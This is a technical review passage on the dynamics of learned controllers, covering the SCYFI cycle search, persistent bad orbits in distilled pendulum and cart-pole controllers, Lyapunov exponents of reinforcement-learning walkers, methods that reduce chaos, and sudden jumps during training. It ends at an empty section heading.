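For general networks of this kind, Eisenmann and colleagues built a search algorithm called SCYFI. It guesses a piece, solves the linear equation and checks whether the solution lies in that piece. If the solution is virtual, the next guess is the piece where it landed. In the map with slopes 0.5 and −3.5 and a constant of 1, a first guess of "left" gives x = 2, which is on the right. The second guess, "right", gives x = 0.22, which is also on the right, so the search ends. For a cycle of k steps, the algorithm guesses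 and corrects k pieces together. After too many failures, it restarts at random.

Trying every combination would be impractical, because a network with M units has about 2^(M·k) combinations for a k-step cycle, or about a million for two units and ten steps. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations that SCYFI tried grew only in proportion to k. In larger networks with a planted equilibrium, the effort grew as a power of M or more slowly, depending on the multipliers. The solutions are exact and include unstable cycles and isolas, which continuation from a known attractor would miss.

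The proof of fast convergence holds only under conditions on the weights, so a search that finds no other cycle does not prove that none exists. A more important limit for control is that the whole closed loop has to be piecewise linear. A pendulum balanced by a ReLU policy does not meet this requirement, because gravity enters the dynamics through a sine. One would first have to replace the pendulum with a learned piecewise-linear model, and the results would be exact only for that model.

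### Jumps in training loss

A network's weights are parameters too, so training can cross bifurcations as it changes them. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient, the slope of the error that training follows, becomes infinite if a stable equilibrium or cycle goes to infinity as its multiplier approaches 1. The next update can then move the weights far from their current values. They also proved that the gradient vanishes at a border collision of a stable equilibrium or cycle, which leaves training without a signal.

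The first test used a toy network with only two trainable weights, which learned to reproduce a 16-step cycle. SCYFI mapped the bifurcations by searching for cycles at each point on a grid of weight values. The bifurcation curves followed the places where the error changed steeply, and the error jumped when a training run crossed one of these curves.

The second test used voltage recordings from a rodent brain cell and a network with 272 weights and 2²⁰ linear pieces. The network's training error jumped steeply several times. At the jump examined most closely, an equilibrium or cycle went to infinity. The network had been reproducing the cell's spikes quite well before this jump, but its output diverged just afterward.

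A training method called generalized teacher forcing avoids this type of bifurcation. At each step, it mixes a fraction α of the state inferred from the data into the network's own state. If the norms of the two weight matrices add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 is enough. For r = 1.25, that means any α between 0.2 and 1. These networks modeled recorded signals and did not control anything, but the theorems concern the network's equations and hold in any number of dimensions.

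### Persistent bad motions in trained controllers

The most direct work on learned controllers is *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, by Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023). They used two standard simulated benchmarks. In one, a weak motor has to swing up a pendulum and balance it. In the other, a cart has to do the same with a pole by moving along a track. For each task, they trained a deep network with TD3, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, then fitted simpler controllers to its behavior. These were short algebraic formulas and networks with a single layer of 10 or 25 neurons. They also tested a pendulum formula that another group had published.

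A simulator moves a machine forward in small time steps. The explicit Euler scheme updates the position with the old velocity, while the semi-implicit scheme updates the velocity first and then uses the new value to update the position. Both approximate the same physics, so a good controller should work with either. The pendulum controllers were trained on the semi-implicit scheme with steps of 0.05 seconds. The table gives their average return over 100 episodes, where 0 would be perfect.

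| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit scheme (training) | Explicit scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Fitted formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |

In the training simulator, the four are nearly indistinguishable. Under the other scheme, the losses of both formulas are roughly four to five times as large. The effect of the time step is harder to read from averages, because halving it doubles the number of steps in an episode, which roughly doubles the deep network's losses too. With the training scheme at half the step, the published formula scores −318, which is therefore hardly worse per step than its original −150.

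To find out what was going wrong, Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for starting states that made the accumulated penalty as large as possible. They call a motion persistent if it never comes within a set distance of the target. When the search found a persistent motion, they used Newton's method to look for an exactly repeating orbit nearby.

With the published formula, the pendulum can keep turning over forever instead of stopping at the top, although all 100 of the paper's test runs in the training simulator reached the top. This orbit appears with the explicit integration scheme at the original time step, and with both the explicit and semi-implicit schemes at steps of 0.01 seconds and below. As the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds, the time per turn rises from 1.66 to 1.84 seconds with the explicit scheme and falls from 2.02 to 1.87 seconds with the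 semi-implicit scheme. This convergence suggests that a real pendulum with this controller would have the same orbit and that the training simulator was too coarse to show it.

Some of the fitted formulas failed even under training conditions. The worst episode had a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −π² per step. That is the reward for hanging straight down at rest, so the controller never lifted the pendulum in that episode.

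The deep networks did better but still performed poorly in some cases. On the pendulum, the search found no stable orbit, only some starting states with unusually poor returns. On the cart-pole with the semi-implicit scheme, the deep network's worst 2,000-step motion scored 307 at the training time step of 0.01 seconds and about −396,000 at half that step. The score also penalizes speed.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more bad motions and that robustness grows with the number of parameters. Their averages support this on both tasks, but the worst cases fit the pattern less well. On the cart-pole, the 25-neuron network's worst value was −2.7 million, compared with −41,000 for the formula. The study covers two tasks with one deep network for each, so its results support a warning about distilled formulas, which engineers like because they can read them, more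 than a general law about size.

### Proving that an orbit exists

A simulated orbit could be an artifact of rounding. To exclude this, Cyranka and colleagues treat all states of the orbit as unknowns at once. A function G lists the difference between each state and the one that the simulator computes from its predecessor, so G is zero exactly on a true periodic orbit. Let x̄ be the approximate orbit from the computer, DG the matrix of derivatives of G, and A an approximate inverse of DG(x̄). The proof needs three bounds:

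‖A·G(x̄)‖ ≤ Y, 
‖I − A·DG(x̄)‖ ≤ Z₀, 
‖A·(DG(x̄ + δ) − DG(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ for every δ of size up to r*.

Y is the size of the first Newton correction, Z₀ measures the error in the inverse, and Z₂ measures how much the derivatives vary near x̄. If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, there is exactly one true orbit within r* of x̄. This is because the map T(x) = x − A·G(x) moves x̄ by at most Y and multiplies distances between points within r* of x̄ by at most Z₀ + Z₂. T therefore maps the ball of radius r* around x̄ into itself, and applying it repeatedly from any point in the ball converges to the same point, where G is zero.

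As an example, consider the two-step oscillation of the tanh loop at a = 1.2 and k = 2.3, whose amplitude solves G(x) = 2.2·x − 2.3·tanh(x) = 0. With x̄ = 0.37, A = 5.3 and r* = 0.01, the bounds are Y = 0.00096, Z₀ = 0.003 and Z₂ = 0.08. The condition holds, so a true oscillation exists with an amplitude within 0.0011 of 0.37.

A computer's result counts as a proof only if its bounds hold despite rounding errors. Interval arithmetic ensures this by replacing each number with an interval that contains it. The intervals widen as calculations accumulate, particularly over long episodes with a network whose layers have 400 and 300 units, so the group could not prove the bad returns of the deep cart-pole controller. The intervals widen less for periodic orbits because the method solves for all states together instead of simulating them one after another. The software also stops with an error if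 an interval touches a kink in the network or the simulator, so a successful proof shows that the orbit avoids every kink.

In this way they proved that periodic orbits exist for several formulas and for the deep cart-pole network. The cart-pole proofs cover both schemes, at the training step and at close to half that step. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a deep network controller. The orbits are harmless-looking wobbles near the upright position, notable because their existence could be proved for a network of this size. The same controller's violent motions have been found numerically but not proved.

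### Turning a hard loss of stability into a soft one

A designer who knows where a bifurcation lies can delay it or change its type, and *Bifurcation Control* (Chen, Moiola and Wang, 2000) reviews methods for doing so. Linear feedback changes the multipliers of the fixed point at zero, which moves the critical parameter value. Cubic feedback leaves those multipliers unchanged but can determine whether the loss of stability is hard or soft.

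In the tanh loop with k = 1.5, the cubic term 0.5·x³ makes the loss of stability at a = 2.5 hard. If the controller also subtracts x³, the coefficient becomes −0.5 and the loss of stability becomes soft. Zero still loses stability at a = 2.5, but at a = 2.51 the state settles at about 0.14 instead of running away. The basin of attraction still has an edge if the motor cannot push harder than 1.5. At a = 2.5, the plant's growth beyond x = 1 exceeds that limit, so no feedback can bring the state back.

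For period doubling in maps, Chen and colleagues report that cubic feedback can always make the new two-step cycle stable if the control input can influence the unstable direction. They also describe washout filters, which pass only changing signals to the controller. Feedback through these filters is zero at every equilibrium, so it does not move the equilibria even if the model is inaccurate. In a model of a heated fluid loop, such feedback delayed and softened a Hopf bifurcation.

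### What the method needs

Little published work seems to apply continuation to policies from modern reinforcement learning. *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses ideas from the continuation literature to decide how much an agent should explore during training, not to follow the behavior of a closed loop. Most of the methods needed to do so already exist. A search like that of Cyranka and colleagues can find a bad orbit, and continuation could then follow it as the pendulum's mass or the motor's delay changes, back to the value at which the orbit first appears. However, a cycle that repeats after exactly 28 steps at one parameter value may never repeat exactly at the next. Cyranka and colleagues met this problem with the time step and sometimes had to let the step vary to obtain a proof.

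Continuation also needs equations for the whole system. The network's equations are known from its weights, but those of the machine and its surroundings rarely are. Control-based continuation tries to avoid needing these equations by running on the machine itself. An added feedback loop holds the system on a cycle, even an unstable one, while the parameter changes. *Theoretical analysis of a derivative free control based continuation algorithm* (2025) shows such a controller following cycles around a fold, so far only on a simulated oscillator. On hardware, an engineer would have to bring the machine close to the dangerous behavior to map it.

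Bifurcations can be fully mapped only when the number of parameters is small. With one parameter, bifurcations are points, and with two they are curves that can be plotted in a plane. With five parameters and ten values of each, a grid has 100,000 points, and nobody can map all 272 weights of even a small network. It is still feasible to follow one path through the space of weights, such as the path that training took.

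Finally, the computation needs a known equilibrium or cycle to start from, so it misses isolas until a search or chance finds a point on one. A chaotic attractor has no single stable cycle to follow, so Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby motions separate, are more useful there.

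## Do controllers trained by reinforcement learning behave chaotically?

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its parameters so that it collects more reward. Many controllers trained this way are chaotic when they control a simulated body with legs, meaning that two runs that start almost identically soon move quite differently. Most of the evidence comes from one research group, and it is clearer that the chaos exists than how much harm it does.

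### What a Lyapunov exponent measures

Start two copies of a closed loop a tiny distance δ₀ apart and let both run. If δₜ is their distance after t steps, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ₁ = lim (1/t)·ln(δₜ/δ₀),

where first δ₀ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. The distance grows or shrinks roughly like e^(λ₁t). At an equilibrium with a single multiplier m, λ₁ is simply ln|m|, so the tanh loop has an exponent of −0.69 when its multiplier is 0.5. Unlike a multiplier, the exponent also exists for motions that never settle or repeat, because it averages the growth along the way.

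A positive Lyapunov exponent limits how far ahead the state can be predicted. An error of 0.0001 that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step reaches size 1 after ln(10,000)/0.1, or about 92 steps. A sensor ten times as accurate adds only 23 steps, while halving the exponent doubles the prediction horizon. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) puts the horizon at 1/λ₁, which is 10 steps here. An error grows only 2.7-fold in that time, so an accurately measured state stays predictable for much longer.

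A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents. A small ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid as the system runs, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume.

In 1980, Benettin and colleagues published the usual algorithm for computing all the Lyapunov exponents. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) gives it in pseudo-code. The program starts with one small deviation vector per state variable, all at right angles to one another, and carries them along with the motion. Left alone, they would all turn toward the direction of fastest growth. Every few steps, the program therefore keeps the first vector's direction and subtracts from each later vector its components along the earlier ones. It records the resulting lengths and rescales the vectors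 to their original size. Each exponent is the average logarithm of one vector's growth per step.

For example, the map x → 1.1x + y, y → 0.5y turns the vector (1, 0) into (1.1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0.5). Subtracting the second vector's component along the first leaves (0, 0.5). The lengths 1.1 and 0.5 give exponents of 0.095 and −0.69, which sum to −0.60.

A positive largest Lyapunov exponent and a negative sum of exponents indicate a chaotic attractor only if the motion also stays bounded. Researchers commonly interpret these signs as chaos, and a positive largest exponent with a positive sum as outright instability. In the example, the exponents have the signs of chaos, but x goes to infinity.

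### Measurements on seven simulated tasks

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) computed these exponents for trained controllers on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated benchmarks. Three simple tasks have four state variables each: holding a point mass at a fixed spot, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four tasks have 18 state variables each. In three of them, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the fourth, a cheetah-like body has to run.

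They trained three controllers per task with each of three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a predictive model of the task and trains the controller on the model's predictions. For each controller, they ran 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting states, using deviations of 0.0001 and re-orthogonalizing them every 10 steps. The estimates had stopped changing by step 1,000.

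A baseline that took no actions had a largest exponent of zero on every task, so the sensitivity comes from the controllers and not from the machines alone. This comparison is weak for walking, though, because an unpowered walker falls down and lies still.

All three simple tasks had negative exponents with SAC and TD3. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on those tasks, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.033 per step. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the largest exponent was positive and the sum of the exponents was negative for all three algorithms.

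Young and Pugeault attribute the difference between tasks to the reward. The simple tasks reward the controller for holding the whole system in one place, whereas a reward for walking does not specify many details of the motion. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer V3 was trained with the same rewards on the simple tasks and was still chaotic.

Training can also remove sensitivity. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with internal memory on mazes and simple video games. Once the controllers had adapted to a task, they settled into stable cycles, and small deviations shrank on average over 1,000 steps, whereas they grew in untrained networks. The setting favors this result because the player, unlike a walking robot, returns to the start after every finished episode, which erases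 differences in position. Li and colleagues credit these regular resets with helping the cycles form.

### A chaotic controller can still do its job

Suppose the controller of the tanh loop can only push by a fixed amount in one direction or the other, so that the loop becomes

x → 1.2·x − 0.1·sign(x).

If the state starts within 0.5 of zero, it ends up within 0.1 of zero and stays there. But the gap between two nearby states grows by 20% per step unless they fall on different sides of the switch, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.2, or about 0.18, and no equilibrium or cycle can be stable. An error of 0.0001 grows to 0.1, the scale of the whole motion, in about 38 steps.

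This is a small case of a general result that Potapov and Ali proved in *Chaotic neural control* (2001): controls with discrete values, applied at discrete times, typically create a chaotic attractor near the equilibrium they are meant to stabilize. They also found positive Lyapunov exponents in networks that had learned such control by reinforcement learning. Dreamer V3 encodes its observations partly in discrete categories, so its actions could jump while the state changes smoothly. This may contribute to its mild chaos in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tested it.

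The switching loop also illustrates the main objection to treating chaos as a defect. A positive exponent shows that the exact motion cannot be predicted, but it does not show that the controller will fail. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) describes passive walkers, which have no controller and walk down a slope by their own dynamics, and even their gait can become chaotic through a cascade of period doublings. The highest exponent that Young and Pugeault list for Dreamer V3, 0.169, is for a standing walker that earned 973 of 1,000 possible points.

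They answer this objection by computing a separate exponent for the reward. They treat the sequence of rewards as motion in one variable and measure how fast the rewards of two neighboring runs separate. This exponent was negative on the simple tasks and positive on the other four. In one example, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005° made SAC walkers separate after about 50 steps and finish with clearly different total rewards. Some tiny perturbations drastically lowered the total reward, even though the same controller did well on average.

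The reward results only partly answer the objection. They support it on the simple tasks, where Dreamer V3's motion was chaotic but its reward was not. On the hard tasks, the reward exponent measures how fast small differences in reward grow, not how large they become. Two walkers whose rewards vary between 0.9 and 1 in different orders can have a positive reward exponent and nearly equal totals. An operator needs to know how bad the worst runs are and how often they happen, but the study's main reward comparison uses interquartile means, which leave out the lowest quarter of results, where falls would appear.

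How often a chaotic robot falls may be predictable even if its individual steps are not. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that in many chaotic systems, the long-run share of time spent in each state is stable. They prove that the distribution of total reward changes smoothly with the starting state if the distribution of next states does too and if future rewards are discounted enough to outweigh the remaining sensitivity. A fully deterministic, fully observed chaotic simulation violates these conditions, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues expect the noise in most practical systems to restore them.

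Research on falls gives little reason to measure danger by the exponent. Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues (2021), in *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures*, distinguish local stability, the response to tiny perturbations, from robustness, the largest perturbation a walker survives. They compared measures of local stability with the largest step in the floor that simple simulated walkers could handle. For most measures, the correlation with robustness differed between two walkers, and even between two ways of writing the same walker's equations. The only measure that predicted robustness consistently was how much a foot strike multiplies small deviations.

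Williams and Martin (2023), in *Predicting fall risk using multiple mechanics-based metrics for a planar biped model*, tested 49 measures, 24 of them Lyapunov exponents, on a simulated biped that received random pushes. The expected number of steps before a fall ranged from about 4 to 10¹⁶, and no single measure predicted it accurately. A combination of measures that excluded the exponents did much better. Estimating an exponent from recorded steps probably takes well over a thousand steps, so the exponents may have predicted poorly partly because they were measured inaccurately. Both studies of falls used either hand-designed controllers or none, and there seems to be no comparable test on walkers with learned controllers.

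### Penalizing divergence during training

Young and Pugeault also tried to make Dreamer V3 less chaotic. Its predictive model is stochastic, so it can sample several possible futures from the same state. At each training update, they sampled three futures of up to 15 steps and added a penalty for how far these spread apart, both in the predicted states and in the model's internal memory. The spread approximates the growth of a small deviation, so the penalty's reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

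The table shows the average total reward and the largest exponent without and with the penalty. The last column compares rewards when random noise disturbs every observation. Neither version was trained with this noise.

| Task | Reward | Exponent | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 | not tested |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 | better |
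| Cart-pole, swing up | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 | better |
| Walker, stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 | similar |
| Walker, walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 | better |
| Walker, run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 | better |
| Cheetah, run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 | similar |

With the penalty, reward falls by at most 8% (for the cheetah) and rises on four of the seven tasks. For the standing walker, the lower exponent extends the prediction horizon for an error of 0.0001 from about 55 to 141 steps. On the other walker and cheetah tasks, the exponent falls by less than a fifth, so these controllers remain chaotic.

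The gains under noise do not match the reductions in the exponent. Among the tasks with a noise test, the standing walker's exponent fell by far the most, yet the walker earns no more reward under noise than before. The swing-up controller does better under noise although its exponent rose. The penalty apparently helps, but perhaps not by lowering the exponent. Training for small spread could also make a controller rely less on any single observation. With three training runs per task, some of the differences may be due to chance.

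Some papers do not aim to reduce sensitivity. *SuPLE* (2024) describes a controller that earns reward for reaching states where deviations grow fast. On a pendulum, this leads it to the upright position, which is the most sensitive state and also the one engineers usually want. A strong penalty on divergence might keep a controller away from such states, though pole swing-up worked well with the penalty above. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that such regularization should make exploration during training more stable instead of making the dynamics predictable.

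### Fine-tuning a finished controller

A second method works on controllers that someone has already trained. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, run the finished controller from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward. At every step, the program finds the reference point nearest to the current observation and looks up the point that follows it. If the next observation lies at distance d from that following point, the reward is

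1/((κd)² + 1), with κ ≈ 2.38.

It is 1 for a perfect match and drops to one half at a distance of 0.42. The original task reward no longer counts. Because the distance includes every observed variable, the controller can't leave any of them unconstrained.

They tested the method on the walker and on a simulated humanoid with SAC and with PPO, another widely used algorithm. The humanoid results before and after fine-tuning were:

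| Humanoid task | Algorithm | Reward | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | SAC | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 |
| Walk | SAC | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 |
| Run | SAC | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 |
| Stand | PPO | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Walk | PPO | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |
| Run | PPO | 12 → 8 | 0.010 → 0.006 |

The change is large for SAC. In the walking humanoid, an error of 0.0001 used to reach size 1 in about 48 steps. Afterward it grows only about 30-fold over a full 1,000-step episode. Young and Pugeault report a tenfold reduction for both algorithms and an improvement on every system, but their PPO results do not show this. With PPO, the exponent falls by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 on five of the six tasks and rises slightly for the walking walker.

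The PPO humanoids are also the clearest evidence against using the exponent to judge how good a controller is. Before fine-tuning, their exponents were 6 to 21 times lower than those of the SAC humanoids, but they failed at the task. They probably fell early and lay still. Fine-tuning then lowered both their exponents and their rewards, as one would expect when even the best available reference run fails.

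The SAC humanoids, however, are the best evidence that chaos can do harm. From the same starting position, the original walking controller fell over and the fine-tuned one stayed upright. The fine-tuning method's developers attribute such falls to the unstable dynamics and report an average gain in reward of 9% on the humanoid tasks. Most of that gain comes from running, where the uncertainty is larger than the gain. The fine-tuned controllers were also trained to imitate one successful run, which could prevent falls regardless of any change in the exponent. The method may fail from starting states unlike those in the reference run, or when the observations omit part of the state.

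*Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026), the doctoral thesis that presents both methods, describes a "tuneable trade-off" between performance and predictability. It also argues that chaotic behavior is a key reason engineers rarely deploy such controllers. That remains a hypothesis, since the experiments on both methods took place in simulation.

### How much of the chaos comes from the simulator?

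Chaos is harder to assess in legged robots because their feet hit the ground. If one of two nearly identical walkers touches down slightly earlier, the two experience very different forces until the other lands. Simulators model these contacts differently, and a Lyapunov exponent describes the whole closed loop, including the simulator, so its value can depend on which simulator is used.

Simulated runs can diverge even without a controller. *PhysLDM* (2026) dropped 300 simulated soft objects twice each from byte-identical inputs. When the two runs diverged, they agreed to less than a millimeter until the object hit the ground, then separated because a microscopic difference had changed which edge or corner touched first.

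A smaller time step does not remove this sensitivity. *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage* (2026) reports on a simulated grasping task in MuJoCo, the simulator that the DeepMind Control Suite uses. At every time step from 1 to 10 milliseconds, 98.5% of repeated runs diverged. The test counts any difference between two records as divergence, however small, so it does not show how fast deviations grow.

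The growth rate could well depend on the simulator's settings. According to *CENIC* (2025), the right time step for most robot simulators depends on object sizes, contact stiffness and control frequency, and a poor choice can produce rattling and unstable contact forces. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares several contact models on a cube dragged across a plane and finds one more sensitive to the time step than the rest. Somewhat reassuringly, two contact models in *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) agreed on whether contacts stick or slip at the usual time step of 2 milliseconds. They began to differ above about 16 milliseconds with an accurate integration scheme, and at smaller time steps with a simple one.

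Contact models that agree on sticking and slipping may still give different exponents, and no published study seems to have recomputed a learned walker's exponents with other contact models or time steps. This is worth doing because Cyranka and colleagues found an endless pendulum rotation that did not appear in the training simulator. It would take little compute to keep the controller's timing fixed, halve the simulator's internal step, and see whether the exponent stays the same.

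## Why does behavior sometimes jump during training?

In training, the slowly changing quantity is the controller itself. Each update changes its weights slightly, but performance sometimes collapses or improves within a few updates. In recurrent networks, this can happen when the weights cross a bifurcation, as the jumps in training loss showed. In reinforcement learning, it can also happen because the effects of a small update grow over a run, because the best policy is discontinuous, or because training crosses a boundary between two outcomes.

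### Small updates with large effects

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, J = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. Many algorithms estimate the gradient of J with respect to the weights and take a small step along it. This makes sense only if J changes smoothly with the weights.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) derives a condition under which a small weight update changes the discounted objective J in proportion to the update's size. If an update changes the weights by ε, the new run differs from the old one by roughly ε·e^(λt) at step t, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. That difference is weighted by γᵗ, so it adds about ε·e^((λ + ln γ)t) to the change in J. If λ is below −ln γ, these terms shrink as t grows, and the total change is proportional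 to ε. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01005 per step.

If λ is above the threshold, the terms grow until the two runs have fully separated, which takes about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. By then, discounting has scaled the remaining rewards by about ε^α, where α = −ln γ/λ, so J can change by as much as ε^α. Because α is below 1, J may have no finite slope, and its graph can be fractal, meaning it stays rough at every magnification.

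In a variant of the paper's simplest example, a tiny parameter change sharply raises the cost without any chaos. A controller sets the next state to 1.05·x + b, the state is confined to the range from −1 to 1, and each step adds a cost of |x|. The state starts at zero, so the total cost is zero when b = 0. When b is one millionth, the state reaches its limit after about 220 steps, and the discounted cost is 13.5 out of a maximum of about 100. When b is a million times smaller still, the cost is 0.8. Here λ is ln 1.05, or 0.049, and α is 0.21.

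The Dreamer V3 walkers that Young and Pugeault measured had exponents more than ten times the threshold for γ = 0.99. The exponent for walking was 0.161, which gives an α of 0.062. With that α, an update would have to be about 66,000 times smaller to halve the bound on the change in J. The bound is a worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller. The SAC humanoids had exponents of 0.003 to 0.006 after fine-tuning, which is below the threshold, so their objective should be smooth at this γ. Lowering γ to 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.105, but a reward 50 steps ahead then has only half a percent of its undiscounted weight.

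The result strictly applies only to runs that never end. If episodes have a fixed length and the dynamics are smooth, J always has a gradient. But with an exponent of 0.161, the terms grow about 3.6 million-fold in the first 100 steps, so the gradient accurately describes the effect of only very small updates.

Wang and colleagues also give a test for roughness. They perturb the weights at random and measure how the variance of J grows with the size σ of the perturbation. If J is smooth, the variance is proportional to σ², which appears as a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. On simulated benchmarks, they measured slopes of 1.98 for a pendulum, 0.86 for an acrobot (a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint) and 0.50 for a one-legged hopper. An engineer could run this test before an update to check whether J is rough near the current weights, but it would not show which update will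 ruin the controller. The networks in these tests had random weights. Wang and colleagues use the theory to explain training failures after they happen.

### When the best policy is discontinuous

When a vehicle approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, the shortest way around is on whichever side the vehicle is already on. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) call the jump between steering left and steering right a policy bifurcation. Here the action jumps as the state varies, whereas an ordinary bifurcation happens as a parameter varies.

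Standard neural network policies are continuous, and so is the vehicle's motion. The vehicle's sideways position when it draws level with the obstacle therefore depends continuously on where it started. If one start leads past the left edge and another past the right edge, some start between them leads into the obstacle. Near the center of the road, the network averages steering left and steering right, so the vehicle drives straight ahead.

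A continuous policy can avoid the collision by always passing the obstacle on the same side, although this means a longer detour from some starts. A safe continuous policy is impossible only under a stronger condition, such as when the possible starts surround the obstacle and must all lead to one goal region. The policy then moves the ring of starts as an unbroken loop, which cannot shrink into the goal region without crossing the obstacle. On an ordinary road, the collision results from rewarding the shorter way around.

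Zou and colleagues trained a policy that proposes several actions with different weights and carries out the one with the largest weight, so its choice can switch abruptly. In simulation, they started vehicles at the center and 1 centimeter to either side. The switching policy chose a side, while a continuous policy violated the safety constraint. They repeated the comparison on a real mobile robot moving at 0.3 meters per second. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the center. With the switching policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

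Ordinary testing would probably miss this fault, because the two policies had similar average returns and the dangerous starting positions lie within a very narrow strip. If the strip were 1 centimeter wide on a 4-meter road, 100 random test runs would have a 78% chance of missing it entirely. Before any training, however, the obstacle layout reveals both the problem and where to test for it.

The same argument applies to weights, although the study does not cover that case. Suppose training gradually turns a policy that passes an obstacle on the left into one that passes it on the right from the same start. Some of the weights in between lead into the obstacle. Training either skips over these weights in one update or passes through a period of collisions.

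### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

When training has several attractors, the starting weights determine which one it reaches. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) constructed an example where the boundary between starting weights that lead to different attractors can be calculated. An agent chooses action E with probability p and action S otherwise. Two of three signals then appear, and the agent has to reproduce them from a two-dimensional memory. Some signals must therefore share a direction in memory, and the agent makes errors when those signals appear together. Signals 1 and 2 never appear together after S, and signals 2 and 3 never appear together after E. Before errors are subtracted, the reward for E is 0.5 higher than for S.

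An agent that mostly chooses S learns to store signals 1 and 2 in the same direction. This works best for the data it collects, but it causes an average error of 1 after E. E then earns 0.5 less than S, so the agent chooses E even less often. An agent that mostly chooses E stores signals 2 and 3 in the same direction and earns the extra 0.5.

If the memory always adapts fully, p changes at the rate

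p·(1 − p)·(0.5 − D(p)),

where D(p) is the additional error after E compared with S. D is 1 for p below 0.38 and −1 for p above 0.62, and it falls from one value to the other in between. It equals 0.5 at p ≈ 0.436, which is an unstable equilibrium. Training that starts at 0.43 ends with the agent always choosing S, and training that starts at 0.44 ends with E. The return improves along the way in both cases, if one measures it with the memory fully adapted to the current policy, so a rising return does not show which side of the boundary the agent is on.

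The exact threshold applies only to the model. In experiments on neural networks trained with PPO, agents that started with opposite preferences came to rank the two actions in opposite order, consistent with the model. One remedy is to keep enough data from rarely chosen actions in the training set.

### Plateaus and sudden improvements

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a threshold in the amount of data. They analyze an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives each possible set of weights a probability and revises it as episodes come in. After n episodes, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

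n·G + C·ln n.

G is the regret, which is how far the average return falls short of the best possible. C is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more weight settings near the solution perform almost equally well. While n is small, a simple solution with high regret can be the more probable one. A more complex solution with lower regret becomes more probable when n/ln n reaches the difference in C divided by the difference in G. The change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on this score.

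One test of the idea used a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Over a typical training run, the mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly constant within each phase and dropped sharply between phases, while the average estimate of C rose from 28 to 126 to 329. If training stopped in the middle phase, the mouse would look competent when the cheese was in the corner but would often ignore it elsewhere.

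The theory predicted the plateaus and the rise in complexity, but not when the jumps would come. To illustrate the formula, a rise in C of 98 and a drop in regret of 0.1 would put the change at about 8,900 episodes. Elliott and colleagues did not use it this way, because nobody has worked out how the Bayesian learner relates to ordinary gradient training. Instead, they fitted an equation to the finished runs. It puts the first improvement after the random phase at

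−180 + 688·α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

updates, and its errors are at most 9.1%. With α = 0.5, this gives about 920 updates for γ = 0.98 and 1,670 for γ = 0.99. According to the fit, a larger α delays the change, even though the paper argues that a larger α gives the mouse more incentive to leave the first phase. Incentive alone evidently does not set the timing.

### Why more training problems can cause collapse

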